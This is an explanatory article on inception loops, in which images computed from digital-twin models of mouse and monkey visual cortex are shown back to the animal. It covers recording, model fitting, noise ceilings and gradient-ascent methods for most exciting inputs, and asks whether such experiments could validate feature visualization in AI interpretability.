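# Testing interpretability methods on real neurons: images synthesized from models of visual cortex and shown back to the animal

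## The method and the claim made for it

An inception loop is an experiment in which neuroscientists use a computer model of an animal's neurons to design images for those same neurons. Walker and Sinz, with colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine and other institutions, named the method in *Inception Loops Discover What Excites Neurons Most Using Deep Predictive Models* (2019). On the first day, an awake mouse looked at about 5,000 photographs, half a second each, while a microscope recorded more than 2,000 neurons in its visual cortex. Overnight, the group trained an artificial neural network to predict the neurons' responses. For each of 150 neurons, they then used the network to compute the image that should excite that neuron most, which they called its most exciting input (MEI). Over the following days, the mouse saw the computed images, and most of the neurons responded more strongly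 to their own MEI than to the comparison images.

Researchers who study AI systems run nearly the same computation. They pick a unit (a single artificial neuron or channel) in a network that processes images, and adjust an image step by step to raise that unit's response. This procedure is called activation maximization, or feature visualization when the purpose is to show people what the unit detects. The pictures can be striking, but it is hard to know whether they represent the unit accurately. With a mouse neuron, researchers can show the image to the mouse and record how the neuron responds. The inception loop may therefore test feature visualization against biological fact, depending on what exactly the experiment checks.

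### Neurons, units and digital twins

A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Electrodes record spikes directly, but the mouse experiment used calcium imaging. When a neuron spikes, calcium flows in and a fluorescent indicator inside the cell brightens, and a microscope can film thousands of cells at once. Walker and Sinz's group estimated each neuron's activity from its brightness and summed it from 50 to 550 milliseconds after the image appeared, which gave one number per neuron per image. This number contains no information about timing within that half second, and it varies between showings of the same image because cortical neurons are noisy.

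Each visual neuron responds to only a small part of the visual field, its receptive field. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex, respond best to an edge or bar at one particular orientation. The usual mathematical description of such a neuron is a Gabor function, a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out toward its border. It fits naturally into a simple model of the response, the linear-nonlinear (LN) model:

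r = f(w · x)

Here x is the image as a list of pixel brightnesses, w is a filter of the same size, and f is a fixed function that rises with its input. The product w · x multiplies the image and filter pixel by pixel and adds up the results. Among all images of equal overall contrast, w · x is largest when x has the same pattern as w. If neurons worked this way, the filter would be the most exciting input, and finding it would not require an inception loop.

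Even in V1, though, linear-nonlinear (LN) models predict responses to natural images poorly. When the response depends on the image in a more complex way, no single filter gives the best image. Testing images directly on the animal can cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, because a recording session has time for a few thousand.

In primates, the signal passes from V1 through areas including V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), a study of macaque monkeys, summarizes what neurons in these higher areas respond to: curvature, texture, faces and combinations of features. Neuroscientists found these preferences piecemeal, using sets of images chosen to test particular ideas, and no formula yet describes the preferences of V4 neurons as the Gabor function does for V1. A method that needs no prior guess about what a neuron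 responds to could therefore help most in these higher areas.

A unit in an artificial network is easier to study than a real neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units, applies a simple nonlinear function, and normally gives exactly the same response each time the network receives the same image. A digital twin is an artificial network built from such units whose final outputs stand for particular recorded neurons. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) define a sensory digital twin as a model that learns the relationship between stimuli and neural responses and is optimized to predict those responses. A Stanford group built one from neural recordings of mice watching action films, including *Mad Max*, according to Weiler in the podcast episode *Building AI Simulations of the Human Brain*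 (2025).

A trained twin predicts the response to any image, including images the animal never saw. Lad and colleagues ran 1.2 million photographs through theirs. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), a study of such models of mouse V1, calls them "response oracles" and says they are not circuit-level mechanistic models of the cortex. Researchers can inspect every unit inside a twin, but training rewards only accurate predictions, so the inner units need not correspond to anything in the mouse.

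### The loop in outline

The experiment has four steps:

1. Record the responses of many neurons to many images.
2. Fit a digital twin to the recordings, and check its predictions on images held back from the fitting.
3. Choose a neuron and change an image step by step so that the twin's predicted response goes up, until it stops rising.
4. Show the finished image to the animal, alongside control images, and measure what the neuron does.

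The check in step 2 covers only images of the kind the animal has already seen, usually photographs. Step 3 deliberately goes beyond these by changing the image to maximize the twin's predicted response. A neural network can be badly wrong about inputs unlike its training data, so an image could score highest because of a quirk in the twin. Walker and Sinz give this as the reason why predictions from such models need verification in the animal. Step 4 is the only point after the fitting at which the neuron's measured response can contradict the model's prediction. Walker and Sinz completed the loop once, and they suggest that further passes could test images close to the MEI to refine the account of what the neuron responds to.

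### What "ground truth" can mean

Ground truth is an answer known independently of the method under test. For real neurons, the term can mean a measured response, a preference that other studies have established, or the mechanism that produces the response. A method that succeeds against one of these may still fail against the others.

In step 4 of the loop, researchers measure the neuron's response to the image, which tests the twin's prediction that the image would excite that neuron strongly. This takes an experiment for a biological neuron, whereas anyone with access to an artificial network can easily run the image through it and read off a unit's response. The response to one image doesn't show whether an untried image would have worked better.

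Neuroscientists have decades of evidence, gathered without digital twins, that V1 neurons in monkeys respond to oriented edges. Lad and colleagues use "ground truth" to mean an established preference of this kind. They built an automated system that describes in words what a neuron responds to, and when it described oriented edges for V1, they counted this as an "internal positive control". The reliability of such a control depends on the earlier studies. The MEIs from mouse V1 contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes instead of the Gabor patches that the textbook would have predicted. That mismatch alone could mean either that the method had failed or that the textbook description did not fit these cells, and researchers had to measure the neurons' responses to find out which.

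The mechanism is the hardest of the three to get. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows what an answer about mechanism looks like where one can be obtained, in a model of fruit fly motion vision whose wiring follows the fly's own connection map. Dhawan intervened on each of the model's 604 classes of connection in turn and measured how the output changed, which gave a complete record of how much each class matters when it alone is altered. Dhawan then used that record to score faster methods, which estimate the effects without carrying out each intervention.

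The results depended heavily on the type of intervention. When the record came from replacing each connection's signal with an average from other stimuli, one such method, edge attribution patching, ranked the connections much as the record did (a rank correlation of 0.87) if its estimates assumed the same replacement. The correlation fell to 0.13 if they assumed instead that the connection went silent. Even a complete record therefore covers only the type of intervention used to make it. This record also describes only the model, and Dhawan does not infer that the fly computes motion in the same way.

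Stanford Medicine (2025) reported that a digital twin of the mouse cortex, trained only on neural activity, could predict the cell types, locations and connections of thousands of neurons, and that the researchers checked these predictions against electron microscope images of the same brain. This test goes well beyond predicting responses, but a list of cells and connections does not explain how the cells compute.

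Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behavior by its internal computations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the inferences needed to get from an observation to such an explanation. A component may contain information that the rest of the system doesn't use. A component may also have a causal effect while its exact role stays unknown, and knowing the roles of several components is not enough to show how they depend on one another. An MEI falls short of a mechanism because it shows what drives a neuron, but not how the neuron's inputs produce that response or what later areas do with it.

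Neuroscientists have learned from studying brains that the activity profiles of single neurons are often not enough to explain how a system computes, as *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out. Using a model adds another difficulty, because the model may reach the same outputs as the animal by other means. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that a mechanism found inside a digital twin is at first only a hypothesis about the animal.

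### Where the claim comes from

The argument for trusting activation maximization begins with an experimental result. When applied to a model of visual cortex, the method produces images that real neurons respond to as predicted. The first conclusion is that the method reveals what neurons respond to, and the second is that people can therefore trust it when they apply it to the units of an AI system. Both conclusions go beyond what the experiment measured.

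Safety researchers hope to use interpretability to audit AI models for undesirable behavior that ordinary testing would miss. An audit is of little use if the tools mislead, and Hu and colleagues warn that feature visualization can produce compelling structure that is only weakly related to the computation it should explain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for a wider range of networks with known explanations on which to validate techniques. Real neurons look like a welcome addition to the test cases because they can be measured and no interpretability researcher designed them.

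The 2024 roadmap contains most of the elements of the argument. Its table of parallel methods in neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability has a row for receptive fields and preferred stimuli, which pairs inception loops with the calculation of "maximizing stimuli for artificial neurons". Mineault and colleagues also recommend using interpretability tools in neuroscience, particularly on digital twins. They list developing new interpretability benchmarks, based on insights from neuroscience and cognitive science, as one of the opportunities.

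The roadmap's chapter on interpretability does not, however, propose inception loops for certifying interpretability tools. The table lists two methods as similar. The recommendation about digital twins concerns tools that have already "proven useful" in AI research, so it presupposes their value and is meant to benefit neuroscience. The call for benchmarks is a single line that does not mention inception loops. Elsewhere the roadmap does call for closed-loop recordings, in which results from the animal help determine what to test next. These recordings are meant to measure how neurons respond to adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool a network) and to test hypotheses about what the brain's learning optimizes.

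One remark in the roadmap even suggests the opposite. Mineault and colleagues call AI interpretability "an ideal neuroscience" because researchers can measure and edit every neuron and weight in an artificial network. On that view, the answers are better known in the artificial network, which makes a tool easier to check. A researcher would normally validate the tool there before applying it to the brain.

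Tolias, the last author of the 2019 mouse paper and a co-author of the roadmap, co-directs the Enigma Project, a Stanford-based non-profit research organization that started in August 2024 with $30 million. Its mission, according to its job notice *Research Engineer*, is to use deep learning to "crack the neural code". It is building a large predictive model of the mouse and primate brain. Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, an interview with the team, mentions recordings from more than 300 mice and describes the model as both a tool for neuroscience and a source of designs for more efficient computer vision.

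A second notice from 2025, the Enigma Project's *Modeling/Interpretability Research Scientist (1 Year Fixed Term)*, comes closer to AI safety. It describes the future model as a "key resource for aligning artificial intelligence models with human-like neural representations", and the successful applicant is to automate feature visualization to understand how the brain represents information. Here too, feature visualization is a tool for studying the brain, and the notice does not assign anyone to test whether it works on AI systems. The abstract of Tolias's talk *Foundation Models and Digital Twins of the Brain* mentions validation by closed-loop experiments, but those experiments validate the group's findings about how neurons represent the world.

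The claim is therefore an inference from the roadmap, and neither Mineault and colleagues nor the Enigma Project's own notices assert it. The closest published argument is probably the positive control that Lad and colleagues describe. They reason, as the claim requires, that if the method gives the right answer where people know the answer, that is a reason to rely on it where they don't. But the unknown cases they have in mind are other areas of the brain, and they ran their verification on the digital twin, so no monkey saw the images.

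## Recording the neurons and fitting a model that predicts them

In the 2019 experiment, Walker and Sinz and their colleagues recorded from five mice whose excitatory neurons carried a gene for a fluorescent calcium indicator. Each mouse sat with its head fixed above a treadmill, 15 cm from a monitor, free to run and move its eyes. It saw 5,000 grayscale photographs once each and another 100 ten times each. Each showing lasted half a second, with a gray screen for 300 to 500 milliseconds between showings. At that pace, the 6,000 showings take about an hour and a half.

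The group used a two-photon microscope, which excites fluorescence with an infrared laser at one depth in the tissue at a time. It scanned ten planes, 5 micrometers apart, about eight times a second. At that spacing, the same cell body often appeared in three or more planes. Software outlined between 5,300 and 8,500 cell bodies per session, and the group trained the model on all the outlines, including possible duplicates. Some of the 37,379 "neurons" from the five mice in the main accuracy comparison are therefore probably repeat counts of the same cell. This makes the sample look larger than it is, but it probably changes the average accuracy little.

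### The four parts of the model

The model takes a photograph, shrunk to 64 by 36 pixels, and outputs one predicted response per neuron. Its core is a convolutional neural network (CNN) with three layers that all the neurons share. The first layer slides a set of small filters across the image and computes how strongly each filter matches at each position. The second and third layers do the same to the output of the layer before. A nonlinear function follows each layer, which lets the core detect combinations of features that no single filter captures. Data from all the recorded neurons are used to train the same filters, so the core is trained on much more data than a model of one neuron would be.

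Each neuron also has its own small readout. The readout learns one location in the visual field and adds up the core's features at that location, using weights specific to the neuron.

The other two parts account for what the animal is doing. Training a mouse to hold its gaze is impractical, so its receptive fields move across the screen with its eyes. A small network called the shifter estimates this movement from pupil position and moves all the readout locations by the same amount. The strength of a neuron's response also depends on the animal's state. A second small network, the modulator, predicts a multiplying factor for each neuron from running speed, pupil size and how fast pupil size is changing.

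Leaving aside that the readout combines features at several spatial scales, the predicted response r̂ of a neuron is:

r̂ = g · f(w · v(x + Δx, y + Δy) + b)

Here v is the list of features that the core computes at a location, (x, y) is the neuron's learned location, and Δx and Δy are the shift for the current eye position. Each neuron has its own weights w and offset b, f is a fixed function that keeps the result positive, and g is the factor from the modulator. The formula resembles an LN model, except that the weights apply to computed features instead of pixels.

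For comparison, the group also trained an LN model by removing the nonlinear functions from the same network's core, which leaves linear steps equivalent to one filter. They kept the shifter and the modulator, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the core's nonlinearity. The CNN predicted responses better than the LN model across the five mice combined.

### Training and early stopping

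The group split the 5,000 photographs at random into 4,477 for training and 523 for validation, and kept the 100 repeated ones for the final test. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the Poisson loss, which for one image is:

L = (1/m) Σ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ log r̂ᵢ)

The sum runs over the m neurons, with rᵢ the measured response of neuron i and r̂ᵢ the predicted one. Each term is smallest when the prediction equals the measurement. The loss suits spike counts, which vary more when they are larger, because it penalizes an error of a given size less when the response is strong. Predicting 2 for a response of 1 raises the loss by 0.31 over a perfect prediction, while predicting 11 for a response of 10 raises it by only 0.05. Squared error would penalize the two equally. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, compared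 the two losses on a later model of mouse visual cortex and found that the Poisson loss gave 9.6% better predictions.

Each training photograph comes with a single noisy response per neuron, and a flexible network will eventually start to fit the noise. The group used early stopping to limit this. After each pass through the training photographs, they computed the correlation between predicted and measured responses on the validation photographs. Once the correlation had failed to rise for ten consecutive passes, they went back to the best version, cut the training step size to a fifth, and continued until progress stopped again. They trained four copies of the network from different random starting weights, and later averaged over the four when computing MEIs.

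### What 77.8% of the noise ceiling means

No model that sees only the image can predict how a neuron's response varies between showings of the same image. Walker and Sinz used the 100 repeated photographs to estimate how much this limits the score. For each neuron, they set aside one showing of each photograph and averaged the responses to the other nine. They then correlated these averages with the responses they had set aside, and they call this correlation the oracle. They plotted the model's correlation against the oracle correlation for all neurons and fitted a straight line through the origin. Its slope was 0.778, which is the reported 77.8%. For this calculation they fixed the inputs to the shifter and modulator at their average values, because the oracle does not use the animal's behavior and a model that does could score above 100%.

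The network's predictions therefore correlated with single responses about 78% as well as an average of nine real responses did. The share of variance explained is lower, because 78% is a ratio of correlations. The oracle correlation is also lower than a perfect model's would be, because an average of nine noisy responses is still somewhat noisy. If the image accounted for a fifth of the variance in a neuron's responses, the oracle correlation would be about 0.37, while a perfect model's would be 0.45, or 120% of the oracle. On this assumption, a score of 77.8% is about 65% of the perfect model's correlation, which means the network explains 42% of the variance that the image could explain.

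Many later studies report that last quantity directly, as the fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE):

FEVE = 1 − (E − N) / (V − N)

E is the model's mean squared error, V is the total variance of the responses, and N is the noise variance, estimated from repeated presentations of the same images. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the neuron's average response scores 0. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues, 2025) cites a FEVE of 0.44 for an earlier mouse dataset with about 5,000 training images. That is close to the 42% above, although that figure rests on an assumption made only for illustration.

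### Choosing 150 neurons per mouse

Computing an MEI is cheap, but showing it to the mouse many times is not, so the group had to choose which neurons to test. They applied these rules in order:

1. Keep the half of the neurons with the highest oracle correlation, since these respond most reliably.
2. Drop neurons within 10 micrometers of the edge of the imaged area, where the microscope might miss them on a later day.
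3. Keep neurons that rank in the top 30% for the CNN's score and also in the top 30% for the LN model's score.
4. Sort the rest by how far the CNN outpredicts the LN model. Going down the list, keep each neuron and discard any later one within 20 micrometers of it, which might be the same cell.
5. Take the first 150 that remain.

Rule 3 makes the comparison fairer to the LN model by removing neurons that no linear filter describes well. But among neurons that both models predict well, rules 4 and 5 favor those for which the nonlinear model has the largest advantage. A central result of the experiment is that MEIs excite neurons more than the LN model's filters do, and one would expect that difference to be largest in these neurons.

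The share of candidate neurons that passed the final cut varied between mice. Before the cut, the five mice had 206, 304, 311, 309 and 346 candidates. The group kept almost three quarters of them in the first mouse and fewer than half in the fifth. They compared MEIs with Gabor patches and photographs only in the fifth mouse, so those comparisons come from the most strictly selected neurons.

The selection of 150 neurons per mouse used only responses to photographs, recorded before any MEI was shown, so it could not guarantee that the neurons would prefer their MEIs. But the selected neurons were all reliable and well predicted, so the share that prefer their MEI does not estimate the share in V1 as a whole.

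### Where the core comes from

Walker and Sinz trained a separate core for each mouse. This keeps the model specific to the animal, but the core can learn only from what one mouse saw in one session. Researchers now often train a core on several animals, freeze it, and fit only the rest of the model to a new animal. *Generalization in Data-Driven Models of Primary Visual Cortex* (Lurz, 2021) found that a model with a transferred core needed only 40% of the data to match one trained directly on the new mouse.

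Another option is to take the core from a network trained to classify photographs, so that neural data are needed only to fit the readouts. In mice, Lurz's pooled core outperformed one taken from VGG16, a standard image classifier, by 33%. Borrowed features have done better in monkeys. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019) used features from the related network VGG-19 and found that they carried over well between types of image. A core trained on the neurons also carried over, but it performed worse overall when trained on only one type of image, which made the training set small. The advantage of borrowed features may come mostly from the shortage of neural data. Du and colleagues later fitted a network with only two convolutional layers to the same 166 monkey neurons and reached a FEVE of 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the VGG-19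 features.

Other methods fall between reusing a core and retraining it. In *AVM*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2025) freeze a core and insert small adapter networks, which they train for each new animal or dataset. The adapters have about 0.11 million trainable parameters, compared with 2.46 million for the model AVM builds on, and its predictions correlated about 2% better with mouse responses.

Pooling doesn't always help. Du and colleagues found that fitting thousands of neurons together gave almost no advantage over fitting each neuron separately, as long as the first layer's filters came from a model trained on all of them. Each mouse had seen about 30,000 images, so each neuron probably had enough data of its own. A pooled core is most useful when recording time is short, as it usually is in an inception loop.

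### How much recording a twin needs

Mineault and colleagues gathered results from ten studies in their roadmap and fitted a curve to accuracy against recording time:

FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

Here t is the recording time, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and a and c are constants fitted to each brain area. They extended the curves and estimated that a model would reach 80% of the explainable variance after about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. A single session with modern electrodes lasts at most three to four hours, so a V4 model would need recordings over several days.

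These numbers are not directly comparable, because the studies used different images and processed their data differently. All but one of the studies used still images. The test images generally resembled the training images, so the estimates are a best case.

Hours of recording are a rough measure of data because studies show very different numbers of images per hour. Du and colleagues showed 7.5 images per second, about seven times the rate of the 2019 experiment, and moved the picture on the screen to follow the mouse's eye. With sessions of two to three hours, their model reached a FEVE of 0.73, compared with 0.31 for an LN model and 0.21 for a model built from Gabor functions. They attribute the improvement over earlier work mainly to the number of images and to cleaner recordings. A deeper network contributed little. One layer gave 0.61, two gave 0.71, and three or four gave 0.73.

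More recording can't make up for a wrong core. Mineault and colleagues simulated neurons that depended partly on features missing from the core. The missing features lowered accuracy at every amount of data, and it leveled off below the ceiling however much data they added. When they fitted their equations to Lurz's mouse data, accuracy rose much more slowly with data for the core than for the readout (a slope of 0.15 compared with 1.13). Their reason for pooling recordings across animals is that one session can be enough to fit a readout but not to learn a good core.

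Wang and colleagues carried out this plan on a large scale, training one core on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted the other parts to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of video for each. Their score is the correlation between the average predicted and average measured response, divided by the highest value a perfect model could reach given the noise. With the shared core, the median neuron in every mouse passed 0.65 after less than 30 minutes of training data, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. In terms of variance, 0.65 corresponds to at most about 42%, so it is not better than Du's 0.73, though videos are harder to predict than still images because the model must also get the timing right.

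The same twins could predict responses to stimuli that no part of the model had trained on, including moving dots, noise patterns and drifting Gabor patches. Sixteen minutes of natural video was enough for them to score above 0.55 on the Gabor patches. Wang and colleagues also measured each neuron's preferred orientation in both the mouse and the twin. Among the 11% of neurons with the strongest orientation preference, the two measurements typically differed by 4 degrees.

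They also give figures for the anatomical predictions that Stanford Medicine reported. A simple classifier given a neuron's readout weights picked the correct cell type out of 11 on average 32% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. It picked the correct visual area out of four 68% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The weights clearly carry anatomical information, but far from enough to identify each cell.

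Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained the largest model of this kind so far, *OmniMouse*, on 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice and 323 recording sessions. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They compared versions with 1 million to 300 million parameters and found that accuracy improved up to about 80 million, then barely changed. Adding sessions kept improving accuracy, though the gains over a model trained on eight sessions were modest. On the main tracks of Sensorium, a competition in predicting mouse visual responses, the 80-million-parameter version scored 0.37 on the 2022 data and 0.33 on the 2023 data, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for the winners.

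These scores are correlations with single responses and are not corrected for the noise ceiling, so they look much lower than those of Wang and colleagues and can't be compared directly with them. OmniMouse can also improve its predictions by using the activity of other neurons or the same neuron's recent activity. That is useful for studying the brain's internal dynamics, but an inception loop depends on the part of the response that an image can control.

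The finding about data is probably the most relevant to designing images. Willeke and colleagues suggest that their stimuli may not have been varied enough, which a larger network would not fix, even though their training data already included some model-generated images like those of 2019.

### Recognizing a poor fit

A low score on the repeated photographs is the most direct warning, provided that researchers look at individual neurons as well as the average. They also have to determine whether a low score comes from poor predictions or from an unreliable neuron. Du and colleagues recorded 29,608 neurons and reported scores only for the 14,504 in which the image explained more than 15% of the variance in the response. Responses in the other half are so noisy that even a correct model would be hard to recognize.

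The learning curve helps to show why a model predicts poorly. If accuracy is still rising when all the data have been used, the model needs more recordings. If accuracy has leveled off well below the noise ceiling, the core is probably missing something that the neurons respond to.

A model can also score reasonably well without learning anything beyond a linear filter. To check for this, Walker and Sinz computed the change to each photograph that would raise the predicted response fastest. In an LN model, this change has the same pattern for every photograph because it is the filter itself, but in their CNN the pattern varied. Without this variation, the MEI would have reproduced the linear receptive field.

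The readout locations offer a check that doesn't depend on prediction scores. Neighboring neurons in V1 respond to neighboring parts of the visual field, but the model doesn't receive this map during training. When Wang and colleagues plotted the learned locations on the surface of the cortex, they found the known map, including its reversal at the border between V1 and the next areas. A scrambled map would have meant that the readouts were fitting something other than the part of the visual field each neuron responds to.

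None of these checks covers responses as strong as those the model predicts for MEIs. Walker and Sinz cropped and adjusted 5,000 new photographs to match each neuron's MEI in size, position and contrast, then ran them through the model of the fifth mouse. For the average neuron, only about two of the 5,000 had a predicted response more than three quarters as strong as the MEI's. A model can therefore predict responses to photographs well with almost no data on the strong responses it will need to predict accurately for MEIs.

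## Computing the image that excites a neuron most

Once a digital twin predicts a neuron's responses well, finding the neuron's MEI is a calculation on the twin. If r̂(x) is the twin's predicted response to an image x, the task is to find:

x* = argmax r̂(x), among images with mean brightness μ and contrast c

Argmax means the image at which r̂ is largest. Contrast here means root-mean-square contrast, the standard deviation of the pixel brightnesses. Without a limit on contrast, the predicted response could rise forever, because doubling the contrast doubles w · x in an LN model. Once the mean brightness has been subtracted, fixing the contrast is the same as fixing the image's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values.

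Research groups impose this limit at different points. Walker and Sinz matched the brightness and contrast of their images after optimization. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) held the norm fixed throughout optimization. The order can matter because a nonlinear neuron's best pattern at high contrast may not be its best at low contrast. Karantzas and colleagues add that equal norms don't guarantee equal effective contrast, since a nonlinear neuron's response also depends on how the light and dark areas are arranged.

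### Gradient ascent

Trying every image is impossible. At the 64 by 36 pixels of the 2019 mouse model, there are about 10^693 images even if each pixel can only be black or white. But the twin is a neural network, so a computer can calculate its gradient: for every pixel, how fast the predicted response would rise if that pixel became brighter. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's weights while the images stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

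1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Compute the predicted response r̂(x) and its gradient ∇r̂(x).
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x ← x + η∇r̂(x), where η is the step size.
4. Reset the image to the allowed brightness and contrast.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the response stops rising, or for a set number of steps.

Karantzas and colleagues used 256 steps. They also used the procedure to lower the predicted response, which gave each neuron's least exciting input (LEI).

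Gradient ascent stops at an image that no small change can improve, but a very different image might excite the neuron just as much or more. Two simple model neurons show how the outcome depends on the type of neuron.

### An LN neuron and an energy neuron

For an LN neuron, the MEI is the filter, scaled to the allowed contrast. Gradient ascent finds it from almost any starting image, because the gradient, f′(w · x) w, is always a multiple of the filter.

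Suppose an image has two pixels and a norm of 1, with no limit on its mean brightness. The filter is w = (3, 4), and f leaves its input unchanged. The starting image (1, 0) gives a response of 3. A gradient step with η = 0.1 produces (1.3, 0.4), which step 4 shrinks to (0.96, 0.29), giving a response of 4.04. The next iteration raises the response to 4.56. The image approaches (0.6, 0.8), where the response reaches its maximum of 5.

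The energy model describes a complex cell, a type of V1 neuron that responds to stripes of the right orientation and width wherever exactly the stripes fall. It has two filters and adds up their squared outputs:

r = (w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)²

Suppose the filters are orthonormal, meaning that each has a norm of 1 and w₁ · w₂ = 0. Any image can then be written as x = a w₁ + b w₂ + e, where e is the part of the image that neither filter picks up. The response is a² + b², and the squared norm is a² + b² + ‖e‖². The response is therefore largest when e = 0, and every mixture of the two filters with the allowed norm produces the same maximum response.

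The starting noise determines the final mixture of w₁ and w₂. The gradient is 2a w₁ + 2b w₂, so each step multiplies a and b by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. If the final image has a norm of 1, a start with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 ends at a = 0.95 and b = 0.32, and a start with a = −0.2 and b = 0.2 ends at a = −0.71 and b = 0.71. Both final images produce a response of 1.

In the standard version of the model, the filters are two Gabor functions whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle. Mixing them gives another Gabor with its stripes in a different position. Any one of these MEIs could also be the MEI of an LN neuron, so it takes several runs to see the difference: the stripes turn up in different places, but the response is the same each time. If the responses differ between runs, the optimization has probably stopped at a lower peak. Methods that compute a set of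 diverse exciting images search for this kind of variation directly.

Walker and Sinz found that their MEIs kept the same shape across different starting images. They concluded that the selected neurons had few obvious invariances and that local peaks were not a problem. Their selection probably contributed to this result, because they had kept only neurons that the LN model predicted comparatively well. A linear filter predicts an energy neuron badly, since the neuron responds identically to an image and its photographic negative. The selection would therefore have excluded most complex cells before the group computed any MEIs.

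### Why the plain algorithm produces noise

On a deep network, the plain algorithm usually produces an image that looks like static. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compare it to an optical illusion for the network, made of nonsensical fine patterns that still produce a strong response. They say that nobody fully understands why these patterns form, but they think one important cause is that many networks shrink the image as it passes through, by skipping positions or pooling neighboring values. When the gradient is calculated backward through these operations, some pixels receive more of it than others, which leaves a checkerboard pattern.

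Training probably contributes too. Photographs contain little energy at high spatial frequencies, which carry the finest detail. A network's errors in handling such detail hardly affect its predictions for photographs, so training does little to correct them. Gradient ascent can build up the fine patterns that the network handles wrongly. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, connect the noise to adversarial images, which exploit the same sensitivity to small, fine changes. They use activation maximization both to visualize units and to create adversarial images.

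Walker and Sinz used three remedies during the optimization, one of which was to average the gradient over their four trained networks. If the networks' errors were independent, averaging would halve the noise and leave the shared signal intact. But all four were trained on the same responses to the same photographs, so errors that came from the data could remain.

They also blurred the image after every step, narrowing the blur as the optimization went on. The noise depends heavily on the starting image and is worst early, when the blur was widest. Olah and colleagues explain that blurring works like a penalty that increases with spatial frequency, so it suppresses real edges along with the noise. Real detail can return as the blur narrows.

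Their third remedy was to damp the high frequencies of the gradient before adding it to the image. They multiplied each component by a factor proportional to (ωx² + ωy²)^−α, where ωx and ωy are its horizontal and vertical frequencies and α = 0.1. This damping is gentle, since the factor for a pattern ten times finer than another is still 63% as large. The group chose α by looking at the resulting images, so their idea of what a good MEI looks like influenced the method.

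Olah and colleagues call this kind of damping preconditioning. It changes the route of the optimization but not the location of the peaks, although it can affect which peak the image reaches. An LN neuron with no limit on contrast, however, has no peak. Each step adds another multiple of the same damped filter, so the damping remains visible in the final image. Walker and Sinz accordingly describe the images from their LN model as "highly regularized" receptive fields. They treated both models the same way, which keeps the comparison between MEIs and linear filters fair in this respect.

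After the optimization, they computed a mask around the part of each MEI that mattered most. They marked the pixels that differed strongly from the image's average brightness and drew the tightest convex outline around them. They softened the edge, replaced everything outside with the average gray and computed the predicted response. Then they trimmed the outline one pixel at a time, repeating these steps until the response first fell below 90% of its initial value. They used the mask to crop the comparison photographs. About a tenth of the predicted response depends on what lies outside the mask, so it does not cover the whole receptive field.

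As another remedy, Karantzas and colleagues averaged the gradient over four slightly shifted copies of the image at each step. For an LN neuron, this has the same effect as blurring the filter, because shifting the image one way is equivalent to shifting the filter the other way. Averaging discourages patterns that excite the model neuron only at one exact position. In V1, however, the exact position of a stripe can matter to the neuron, so averaging may also suppress some detail that the neuron responds to.

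### The same procedure in artificial networks

Neuroscientists took much of this procedure from research on artificial networks. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization, which uses the same formula with a unit's activation in place of r̂. The 2019 mouse study took its damped gradient from Olah and colleagues and its shrinking blur from Audun Øygard, who used it in 2015 to visualize the categories of an image classifier.

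Olah and colleagues describe the history of feature visualization largely as a search for better ways to suppress noise. Erhan's group used almost no regularization, meaning constraints that favor some images over others. In 2015, researchers began to penalize differences between neighboring pixels, blur the image, and shift it randomly during optimization. By 2016, they were using generative networks that had learned from photographs what images look like. Olah and colleagues adjusted the strengths of an image's frequency components instead of its pixels. They ran 2,560 steps and randomly shifted, scaled and rotated the image at each one.

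Zhu and Cangelosi still used a similar method in 2025, with 1,000 steps, on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Many early channels in MobileNet, one of the convolutional networks, produced Gabor-like patterns, like those in the textbook description of V1. The output unit for ladybugs produced red and black spots in all four networks.

An artificial network offers more choices of what to maximize. Researchers can choose a unit at one position, a channel (the same filter at every position) or an output category. With categories, they usually maximize the score that the network computes before converting scores into probabilities. An image can get a high probability for "ladybug" just by lowering the scores of all the other categories. A recorded neuron has only one predicted response to maximize, but there are other important differences:

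| | Neuron in visual cortex | Unit in an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| What the optimization raises | The digital twin's predicted response | The unit's own activation |
| Noise | The neuron's response varies between showings, and the twin learns from these noisy responses | Normally none: the same image gives the same activation |
| Access to gradients | Only the twin's, which stand in for the neuron's | The unit's own, computed exactly |
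| What researchers can check afterwards | Whether the neuron responds as strongly as predicted | The activation, which they already know from the optimization |

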